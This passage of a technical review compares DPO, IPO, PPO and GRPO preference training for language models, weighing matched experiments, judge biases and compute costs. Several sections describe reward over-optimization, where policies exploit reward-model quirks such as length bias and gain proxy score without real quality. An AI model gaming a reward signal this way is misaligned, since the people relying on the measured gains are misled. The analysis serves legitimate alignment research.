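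Tang and colleagues first trained a policy offline on the pairs from an online run. When the pairs were kept in their original order, offline training reproduced the online run apart from small numerical differences, as expected, because the starting model and every update were the same. Shuffling the pairs changes only when the policy sees each one. A little shuffling did no harm, but thorough shuffling removed most of the online run's advantage on three datasets. So with this loss, a policy seems to learn most from a pair when it is currently likely to write responses like those in the pair.

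The second test was more surprising because offline IPO learned little from pairs generated by a policy with a very high win rate. Ordinary fine-tuning on either response should have moved the SFT model towards that policy. IPO's loss, however, depends on the difference between two responses, and both were far from anything the SFT model usually generated. Offline training did better when the SFT model had generated at least one response in each pair.

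Online policies wrote better responses than offline policies but were worse at ranking preference pairs. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the pairs correctly, while online policies ranked fewer than 50% of the same pairs correctly. High accuracy on held-out pairs therefore does not establish that a DPO-trained policy writes good responses.

Tang and colleagues regard the first explanation as mostly refuted, but their own results limit that conclusion. When they fine-tuned on winners instead of using IPO, the shuffled online pairs worked about as well as online training. With larger policies, shuffled pairs also closed much of the gap on two of three tasks. Variety may therefore explain much of the online advantage for larger models, which are the ones developers care about. Tang and colleagues also reject the idea that offline methods must do worse, since a developer can keep refreshing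 the offline pairs with responses from the current policy.

### Over-optimization without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that doing without a separate reward model, which the DPO paper had presented as a simplification, doesn't prevent over-optimization. Two of them had worked on the original DPO paper. The team trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR using DPO, IPO and a third offline loss called SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$ for each.

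All three losses produced the familiar curve, in which quality rises with KL divergence and then falls. With a weak KL constraint, most runs peaked after a quarter of an epoch and then got worse. The smallest model over-optimized almost at once. IPO was the least affected, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline. Tang and colleagues may therefore have given offline training a better chance by choosing IPO rather than DPO.

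This study used GPT-4's win rate against the dataset's summaries instead of a gold reward model's score, so GPT-4's usual biases as a judge apply. But DPO tends to produce longer responses as it drifts, and GPT-4 tends to rate longer responses higher, so if win rates fell anyway, the loss of quality was probably real. Adding a length penalty didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so DPO was exploiting more than length.

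Gao's PPO formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the fit is weak evidence that DPO and PPO over-optimize for the same reason. The study also had no PPO arm, so it can't show which of the two over-optimizes more.

Rafailov and colleagues blame the loss because it leaves most of the policy undetermined. Like the earlier three-response example, their argument shows only that bad solutions exist. But in a toy experiment with a small network and a single preference, training did move a substantial share of the probability to responses outside the data.

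Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, offer a more specific account. Let $h$ be the difference between the two log-ratios in a pair, which is zero when training starts. Close to that point, the DPO loss is approximately

$$\log 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\,h + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\,h^2$$

The middle term pushes the winner up relative to the loser, and the last term acts as a brake. If the current policy wrote the responses, minimizing $h^2$ would on average push the policy in the same direction as a KL penalty. In offline training the responses come from the reference model, so the brake works properly only while the policy is still close to that model. In a worked example with four possible responses, the last term pushed the policy in the same direction as a true KL penalty at high $\beta$. At low $\beta$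 the match quickly worsened, and the two could push in opposite directions.

Nguyen and colleagues weight each pair by how much more likely the current policy is to produce it than the reference model was, and they limit extreme weights. They report that this reduces over-optimization, particularly when $\beta$ is low. If so, offline training can recover some of the benefit of online sampling without generating text.

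Someone who trains DPO for several epochs at a low $\beta$ and reports only the final policy may therefore be measuring performance well after it peaked. The 2023 summarization run used a $\beta$ of 0.5, a fairly strong constraint, so it was probably less exposed to this problem than many later runs.

### Why online training helps when the labels are the same

The online advantage is puzzling, because the proxy learns only from the pairs that the offline arm also has.

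In their TL;DR experiment with the DPO loss in both arms, Swamy and colleagues used human labels and a GPT-4o judge instead of a gold model. Online training beat offline training by a steady 10 to 12 points as they varied the amount of training data. It also led when they instead measured how well each policy fitted the human preference data, with a penalty for drift. Both arms took the same number of updates, so extra updates don't explain the lead. A finished offline policy improved further when they continued training it on its own responses, ranked by a reward model trained on the same pairs.

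They argue that judging is simpler than writing, and that online training wins because it only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple reward. If so, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. They tested this prediction in two ways.

First, they asked for two-word summaries, and online training gained only about 1 point over offline DPO. Second, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a formula that scores a summary by how many words it shares, in order, with a reference summary. This is the part of their study closest to a gold-reward experiment, because the same known reward produced both the labels and the final scores. Online training gave no improvement, although another epoch of offline DPO gave a small one.

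Both results fit the explanation, but each has a simpler reading. Two-word summaries leave little room for any method to improve. With ROUGE-L, the reward depends on a reference summary that the reward model doesn't see, so the model may have been bad at predicting the reward. The experiments would be more convincing with a reward that is complicated but still learnable from the text.

Part of online training's original lead over offline DPO seems to have a different cause, the mismatch between the human-labelled pairs and the policy. The human-labelled pairs in TL;DR came from many models. When Swamy and colleagues replaced them with pairs written by the SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o, online training from the SFT model did only about as well as offline DPO, although a second stage of online training, starting from the offline policy, still helped. The mismatch explanation agrees with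 Tang's finding that offline training does best on pairs close to the SFT model.

### Can a gold model favour one side?

A gold model judges consistently but can still be biased. It is usually trained on human preferences, and it can exaggerate a slight preference for length, as Singhal's WebGPT reward model did. If that happens, length becomes part of how the experiment defines quality. Both methods will learn to favor length from the labels, and whichever produces longer responses will score higher. Tang and colleagues give no response lengths with their curves, so a reader can't check whether this happened.

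The proxy can also have an unfair advantage because it resembles the gold model. In Tang's experiments, both were T5X models (a family of Google language models) that judged two responses side by side, so the rating of one response could depend on the other. A policy trained with IPO or DPO has to give each response its own implicit reward, so it can't fully reproduce preferences that depend on the pairing. The gold labels may therefore have been easier for the proxy to learn than a person's labels. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model scoring one response at a time would have made the comparison more carefully controlled.

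The proxy can also inherit the gold model's mistakes. Suppose the gold model overrates answers that end with a friendly question, and the proxy learns this from the labels. The online policy will then learn to end with friendly questions, and its gold score will rise. Measured against human preferences, the same change would be over-optimization. Gao and colleagues noted that similarities between reward models might keep their results from carrying over to real preferences.

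Noise-free labels are a particular problem for DPO. In the earlier two-response example, the DPO loss had a finite optimum only because labellers sometimes chose the worse response. Gold models usually pick the higher-scoring response every time, so the loss keeps falling as the odds of that response grow, and no value of $\beta$ sets a finite optimum. A reward model trained on such labels also becomes overconfident, but PPO's KL penalty still limits the policy for any finite set of scores. IPO avoids the problem by using a fixed gap, so noise-free labels don't undermine Tang's comparison. They would be a serious flaw in a gold-model experiment that ran DPO for a long time.

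AlpacaFarm provides direct evidence that clean labels change the outcome. When Dubois and colleagues replaced their noisy annotators with a single GPT-4 prompt, over-optimization disappeared, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO. Neither result matched what they saw with human labels. They think a consistent annotator is too easy for a proxy to imitate. They didn't report a DPO run with those labels, so the size of any advantage over DPO is unknown.

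The online advantage is unlikely to be only an artifact of similarity between the proxy and gold reward models. Swamy and colleagues also found it using human labels and a judge from a different model family, neither of which the proxy especially resembled. Their experiment has the usual weaknesses of a GPT judge, but a bias in Tang's gold model can't explain both results.

It is less certain that people would see the gains measured this way. Dubois and colleagues had people judge the PPO policy that had gained 10 points with simulated annotators. It won 43% of comparisons, against 44% for the SFT model it started from. PPO trained on the cleaner GPT-4 labels won 50%, and PPO trained on human labels won 55%. They argue that the simulator is meant for ranking methods, and its rankings closely matched those from human data across the systems they tested. The human side of that comparison did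 not include DPO, so the tie between DPO and PPO is a result about simulated preferences only.

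## Do the studies that favoured PPO pass the same tests?

Two studies from 2024 reported the opposite of the DPO paper's result. Xu and colleagues concluded that PPO beat DPO in every experiment they ran, and Ivison and colleagues found a small average lead for PPO. Both teams had better PPO runs than the DPO paper did, but their DPO runs, judges, sample sizes and data need the same scrutiny.

### One hundred dialogue prompts

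To compare the two policies on the HH dialogues, Xu and colleagues sampled 100 test queries and gave GPT-4 the DPO paper's dialogue prompt, which doesn't mention length. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the positions swapped, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. PPO won 42 comparisons, DPO won 30, and 28 were ties.

A sign test gives the chance of a split at least this uneven if the judge had no real preference. It ignores ties, which leaves 72 comparisons:

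$$z = \frac{42-30}{\sqrt{42+30}} \approx 1.41, \qquad p \approx 0.16$$

PPO won 58% of the decided comparisons, with a 95% interval from 47% to 70%. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.19, so a gap this large would often appear between two equally good policies. Xu and colleagues would have needed roughly 400 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a preference this strong. In 2023, human raters happened to prefer DPO to PPO on summaries also 58% of the time, across almost four times as many judgments.

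GPT-4 also compared each policy with two fixed baselines, and the two policies' results were even closer. PPO beat the dataset's preferred replies 57 to 22, and DPO beat them 55 to 24. Against the SFT model, the scores were 58 to 13 for PPO and 53 to 16 for DPO.

Human raters favoured PPO a little more clearly than GPT-4 did, with 45 wins, 26 ties and 29 losses. Four people judged each pair, but the paper doesn't explain how the team combined their answers. If these numbers are combined verdicts on 100 pairs, the p-value is about 0.06. If they are percentages of 400 separate judgments, and the raters' answers were as correlated as in the 2023 human study, it is about 0.006. The human result is therefore better evidence for PPO than GPT-4's, but how much better depends on how the team combined the answers.

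Neither GPT-4 nor the human judges clearly preferred PPO to iterative DPO, which trains on fresh responses in each round. PPO led 36 to 28 with GPT-4 and 38 to 33 with people, and both gaps could easily be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues don't report response lengths for any of these comparisons, so a judge's length bias could have helped either algorithm.

### A larger gap in reward

The dialogue evidence for PPO is stronger in the scores from a separate reward model, which Xu and colleagues took from the OpenAssistant project. The SFT model averaged 0.532, DPO 0.611 and PPO 0.718, so PPO improved on the SFT model by more than twice as much as DPO did.

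The choice of $\beta$ doesn't explain this gap. DPO scored between 0.597 and 0.611 at the three values the team tried. PPO's worst score, 0.629 at a $\beta$ of 0.2, was still above DPO's best.

However, the gap in reward probably exaggerates the difference in quality. Going from the SFT model to DPO raised the reward by 0.079, and GPT-4 preferred the DPO replies 53 to 16. Going from DPO to PPO raised the reward by more, 0.107, but GPT-4 preferred the PPO replies by only 42 to 30. Part of PPO's extra reward may come from features that raise reward-model scores but don't make GPT-4 prefer a reply. PPO trains against one reward model, so its score would rise if the OpenAssistant model shared some of that model's biases. Differences may also be harder for judges to see when both replies are good.

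### How evenly Xu and colleagues treated the two arms

PPO benefited from a recipe the team had developed through its own experiments. The team trained PPO for five epochs on dialogue and 16 on code, and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. It trained DPO for two epochs on dialogue and one on code, at a single learning rate of $10^{-6}$, though it did try several batch sizes for DPO and reported the best result.

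The difference in epochs is less unfair than it looks, because more passes over the same pairs could easily have made DPO worse. The learning rate was also reasonable, since the DPO paper used the same one. Checkpoint selection is a bigger concern, because DPO can peak early in training and then decline, and Xu and colleagues don't describe choosing a DPO checkpoint on validation data. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) uses a fairer procedure, choosing settings and checkpoints for both DPO and PPO by their win rate over the SFT model on held-out prompts.

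| Difference between the arms | Results it could affect |
|---|---|
| The team chose PPO checkpoints on validation data and describes no such step for DPO | All |
| DPO had only one learning rate | All, especially the failure on code |
| PPO's reference model moved during training, while ordinary DPO's stayed fixed | Mainly code, since the change added only 0.002 to PPO's reward on HH |
| PPO learned directly from test-case results | APPS and CodeContest |
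| The arms used different subsets of the preference pairs | SafeRLHF |

The last row concerns the main safety comparison with Llama 2, in which PPO had a helpfulness of 1.69 and a safety rate of 99.5%, against −2.86 and 95.8% for DPO. The DPO scores are identical to those of a run that excluded every pair with two safe or two unsafe responses. The PPO scores are those of a run on all the pairs. An appendix gives results for both algorithms on each set of pairs:

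| Preference pairs | PPO: helpfulness, safety rate | DPO: helpfulness, safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.69, 99.5% | −1.62, 71.8% |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 5.88, 92.6% | 2.46, 80.8% |
| Also without pairs of two safe responses | −8.04, 94.9% | −2.86, 95.8% |

PPO does better on both measures in the first two matched comparisons, but DPO does better on both in the third, where PPO could learn only about safety and often refused to answer. The main table made an unmatched comparison between PPO trained on all the data and DPO trained on data that made both algorithms less helpful. PPO still looks stronger overall on this dataset, because the third set of pairs would be a poor choice for training a useful assistant.

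### The code results

PPO's biggest win was on CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems. The policy generated 1,000 programs for each problem. The team ran them on the public tests, then ran at most ten on the hidden tests. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Training of Code Llama 34B | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 10.3% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.0% | 0.0% |
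| Iterative DPO | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 19.7% | 22.4% |

PPO's improvement over the SFT model is large and appears on both sets. DPO's score of zero is much less informative. The SFT model it started from could solve 15.2% of the problems, so training must have destroyed an ability the model already had. Xu and colleagues report that the DPO model wrote many meaningless snippets. This run can't represent DPO, by the same standard that ruled out the downloaded PPO model as a baseline in 2023. A lower learning rate or an earlier checkpoint might have avoided the collapse.

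The methods also received different information. PPO got a reward for every program it wrote, based on whether the program passed the tests. Ordinary DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs already in the dataset, which the policy might never have written itself. PPO also needed no learned reward model, so the experiment avoided one of the main weaknesses PPO has when learning from human preferences.

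The APPS results are a somewhat fairer test, because iterative DPO trained on programs written by the base model and labelled by the tests. When none of the five programs for a problem was correct, the team used a solution from the dataset as the winner. Iterative DPO still scored below the SFT model at 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters. On introductory problems at the largest size, it solved 34.2%, compared with 38.6% for the SFT model and 44.4% for PPO. But PPO's advantage was not universal here either, since at 7 billion parameters it solved 29.4%, compared with 30.0% for the SFT model.

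These experiments support PPO for tasks where a program can check the answer. They provide little evidence about how PPO compares with DPO when the only feedback is human preferences.

### A smaller lead in a better-matched study

Ivison and colleagues gave DPO and PPO the same base model and the same preference data, and repeated the comparison on five datasets. They tested the resulting models on benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, safety and other abilities. PPO's average score was 0.7 points higher than DPO's. It did better on coding and safety, but its truthfulness score was 2.5 points lower.

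This is much weaker than a claim that PPO always wins, and it doesn't support the view that DPO is generally better. The gains were also uneven across datasets. Almost all of the safety gain came from the Chatbot Arena votes, where the safety score was 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO. That difference alone adds 2.4 points to the average safety gain over the five datasets. This result is therefore not a good reason to expect PPO to make a model safer when developers use other preference data.

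Variation between runs could account for some of the lead. The paper reports average scores of 62.2 in one table and 61.7 in another for what appears to be the same PPO set-up, a difference of 0.5. If that is typical of the noise between two runs, averaging over five datasets brings the standard error of the average lead down to about 0.2 points, and a lead of 0.7 would probably be real. This is only a rough check, because one repeated result is very weak evidence about noise.

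The result also depends on when training stops. The best PPO model trained by Ivison and colleagues kept improving for three epochs on AlpacaEval 2, which measures chat quality. Its score peaked after one epoch on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and after half an epoch on IFEval, which tests whether responses obey explicit instructions. Someone who measured only chat quality would have kept training and missed the declines on the other two tests.

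PPO produced higher quality than DPO but took about eight times as long to train a 13-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback (three days versus nine hours). PPO's reward model took around ten hours to train.

### Why developers chose DPO

The best argument for DPO is that it needs less compute. This can lead to better models, because a team with a fixed compute budget can try many DPO settings or datasets in the time one PPO run takes. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the successors to the Tülu 2 models, gives the clearest account of this trade-off. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO took about 4 hours on one, so a PPO run used about 14 times as many machine-hours.

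The Tülu 3 team first compared several algorithms on UltraFeedback, starting from an early SFT model with an average benchmark score of 55.7. Plain DPO scored 55.2 and two PPO runs scored 54.5 and 55.5, so none of them improved on the starting model. A version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response reached 57.3 with its best settings.

That version was also tried with six settings, against two for PPO and one for plain DPO, which gave it more chances at a high score. Its scores ranged from 46.8 to 57.3. With the other settings fixed, cutting training from three epochs to one raised the score from 53.4 to 57.3. Plain DPO was trained only for three epochs, so it might have improved by a similar amount with one. The 3.9-point gain is more than five times PPO's average lead in the Ivison study, although the two studies used different sets of benchmarks.

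Later the team ran a more careful comparison. They trained a reward model on one of their DPO preference datasets and gave PPO the same prompts. PPO's average scores were similar to DPO's but slightly lower. The team tried several KL penalties for PPO but trained the reward model only once and didn't tune it. They note that more tuning might have improved PPO.

DPO had a less obvious advantage in this comparison. The team had been building its preference data by testing which mixtures gave the best DPO models, so the selection favoured pairs that worked well with DPO, even if both methods were then trained on identical pairs. Repeated PPO runs might have led to a different mixture, but they would have taken far more compute.

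Replacing UltraFeedback with the team's best mixture improved the DPO model's average score by 1.8 points at 8 billion parameters and 3.3 at 70 billion. If DPO's low training cost lets a developer find better data, DPO may produce the better model even when PPO would do better on any given dataset.

Meta had the resources to run PPO at scale and gave similar reasons for choosing DPO. Its main example of better performance was IFEval, but it published no PPO scores. Its method also differed from the DPO of 2023. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes six rounds of training. The loss included an extra term that kept the probability of the preferred response from falling, and it ignored formatting tokens, which had caused repeated or abruptly shortened responses. Meta also trained a reward model and used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 responses for supervised fine-tuning. Its experience therefore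 supports a pipeline that combined DPO with fresh data and a reward model.

The Tülu 3 team chose DPO for training on preferences but still used PPO afterwards, on mathematics and instruction-following tasks with answers that a program can check. At 8 billion parameters, the PPO stage raised the GSM8K score from 84.3 to 87.6 and the overall average from 64.4 to 64.8.

### Matched comparisons since 2025

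By 2025, researchers often used GRPO instead of PPO as the online method, so newer studies give less direct evidence about PPO. They are more useful for separating the effect of the loss from that of fresh responses. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with offline DPO, online DPO, GRPO and semi-online DPO, which updates the model that writes the training responses only every few steps.

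The team trained separate models for mathematics and for general instructions. A program checked the mathematics answers, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses to general instructions.

| Training | MATH500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0% |
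| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3% |

Every method that used fresh responses beat offline DPO, by a very large margin on AlpacaEval 2. The choice between online DPO and GRPO mattered much less. They were nearly level on mathematics, online DPO led by 7.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, and GRPO led by 3.9 on Arena-Hard. Even offline DPO learned from checked answers here, which makes it hard to treat DPO's failure on CodeContest in Xu's study as a general limit of the method.

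The comparison was fair to offline DPO in that its training responses came from the model it started from. But the online methods could get new labels from the reward model or the answer checker throughout training. That advantage is reasonable if new labels are easy to get, but it means the experiment doesn't show which method learns more from a fixed set of human preferences. Responses also grew longer in the online instruction runs as the policy exploited the reward model's length bias. The team chose checkpoints by length-adjusted reward to limit this, and the AlpacaEval scores also correct for length, but some of the gap may still come from longer responses.

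Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, found a similar gap on another 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They used the same prompts, reward model and number of examples for online and offline training. On AlpacaEval 2, the online versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as those of the offline versions.

They then closed the gap without collecting fresh responses. During offline training, their method regularly replaces the reference model with the policy from the previous step and keeps the ratio of the two models' probabilities for each token between 0.22 and 4.48. With both changes, offline training matched online training, and for GRPO it was more than six times faster. The method worked less well on data to which the starting model assigned very low probability, so the quality of the offline pairs still mattered.

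Liu and colleagues explain this through prospect theory, a model of how people misjudge probabilities. They argue that online sampling and limits on probability ratios bring training closer to the way people perceive a model's outputs. The experiments don't depend on that explanation. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, which the online arms also did. A simpler explanation is that a looser constraint may account for some of the advantage usually credited to fresh responses, as it seemed to in Ackermann's PPO experiments on summaries.

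Shi and colleagues also constructed a theoretical case in which RLHF and offline DPO reach equally good policies and online DPO finds a better one. The policy has a single adjustable parameter, limited to values between −4 and 4. Offline DPO settles between 0 and 2, while online DPO, which trains on the policy's own samples, pushes the parameter to 4, where the true reward is higher. This proves only that such cases exist, but like the experiments, it treats the source of the responses as a separate choice from the loss.

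*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls DPO the most widely adopted approach to preference training and attributes this to its simplicity and efficiency, but some recent open recipes have moved to online training. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trains on the HH prompts without using the dataset's preference labels. The policy writes its own responses, an open reward model scores them, and a penalty reduces the reward for excessive length. The recipe doesn't include a matched DPO arm, so it isn't evidence of which method is better.

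*Large Language Models* (October 2026), an overview for engineers, still repeats the 61% and 57% win rates from the TL;DR experiment, with a warning that the models had at most six billion parameters.

The best-matched comparisons of PPO with ordinary offline DPO still show close results. Ivison and colleagues found PPO slightly ahead, the Tülu 3 team found it slightly behind, and Karouzos and colleagues, in their 2026 experiments, found each method better on some tasks. The evidence that online training beats offline training is considerably stronger, at least when a good reward model or an answer checker can keep labelling new responses. DPO's loss also works with those responses, so the advantage of online training isn't unique to PPO.
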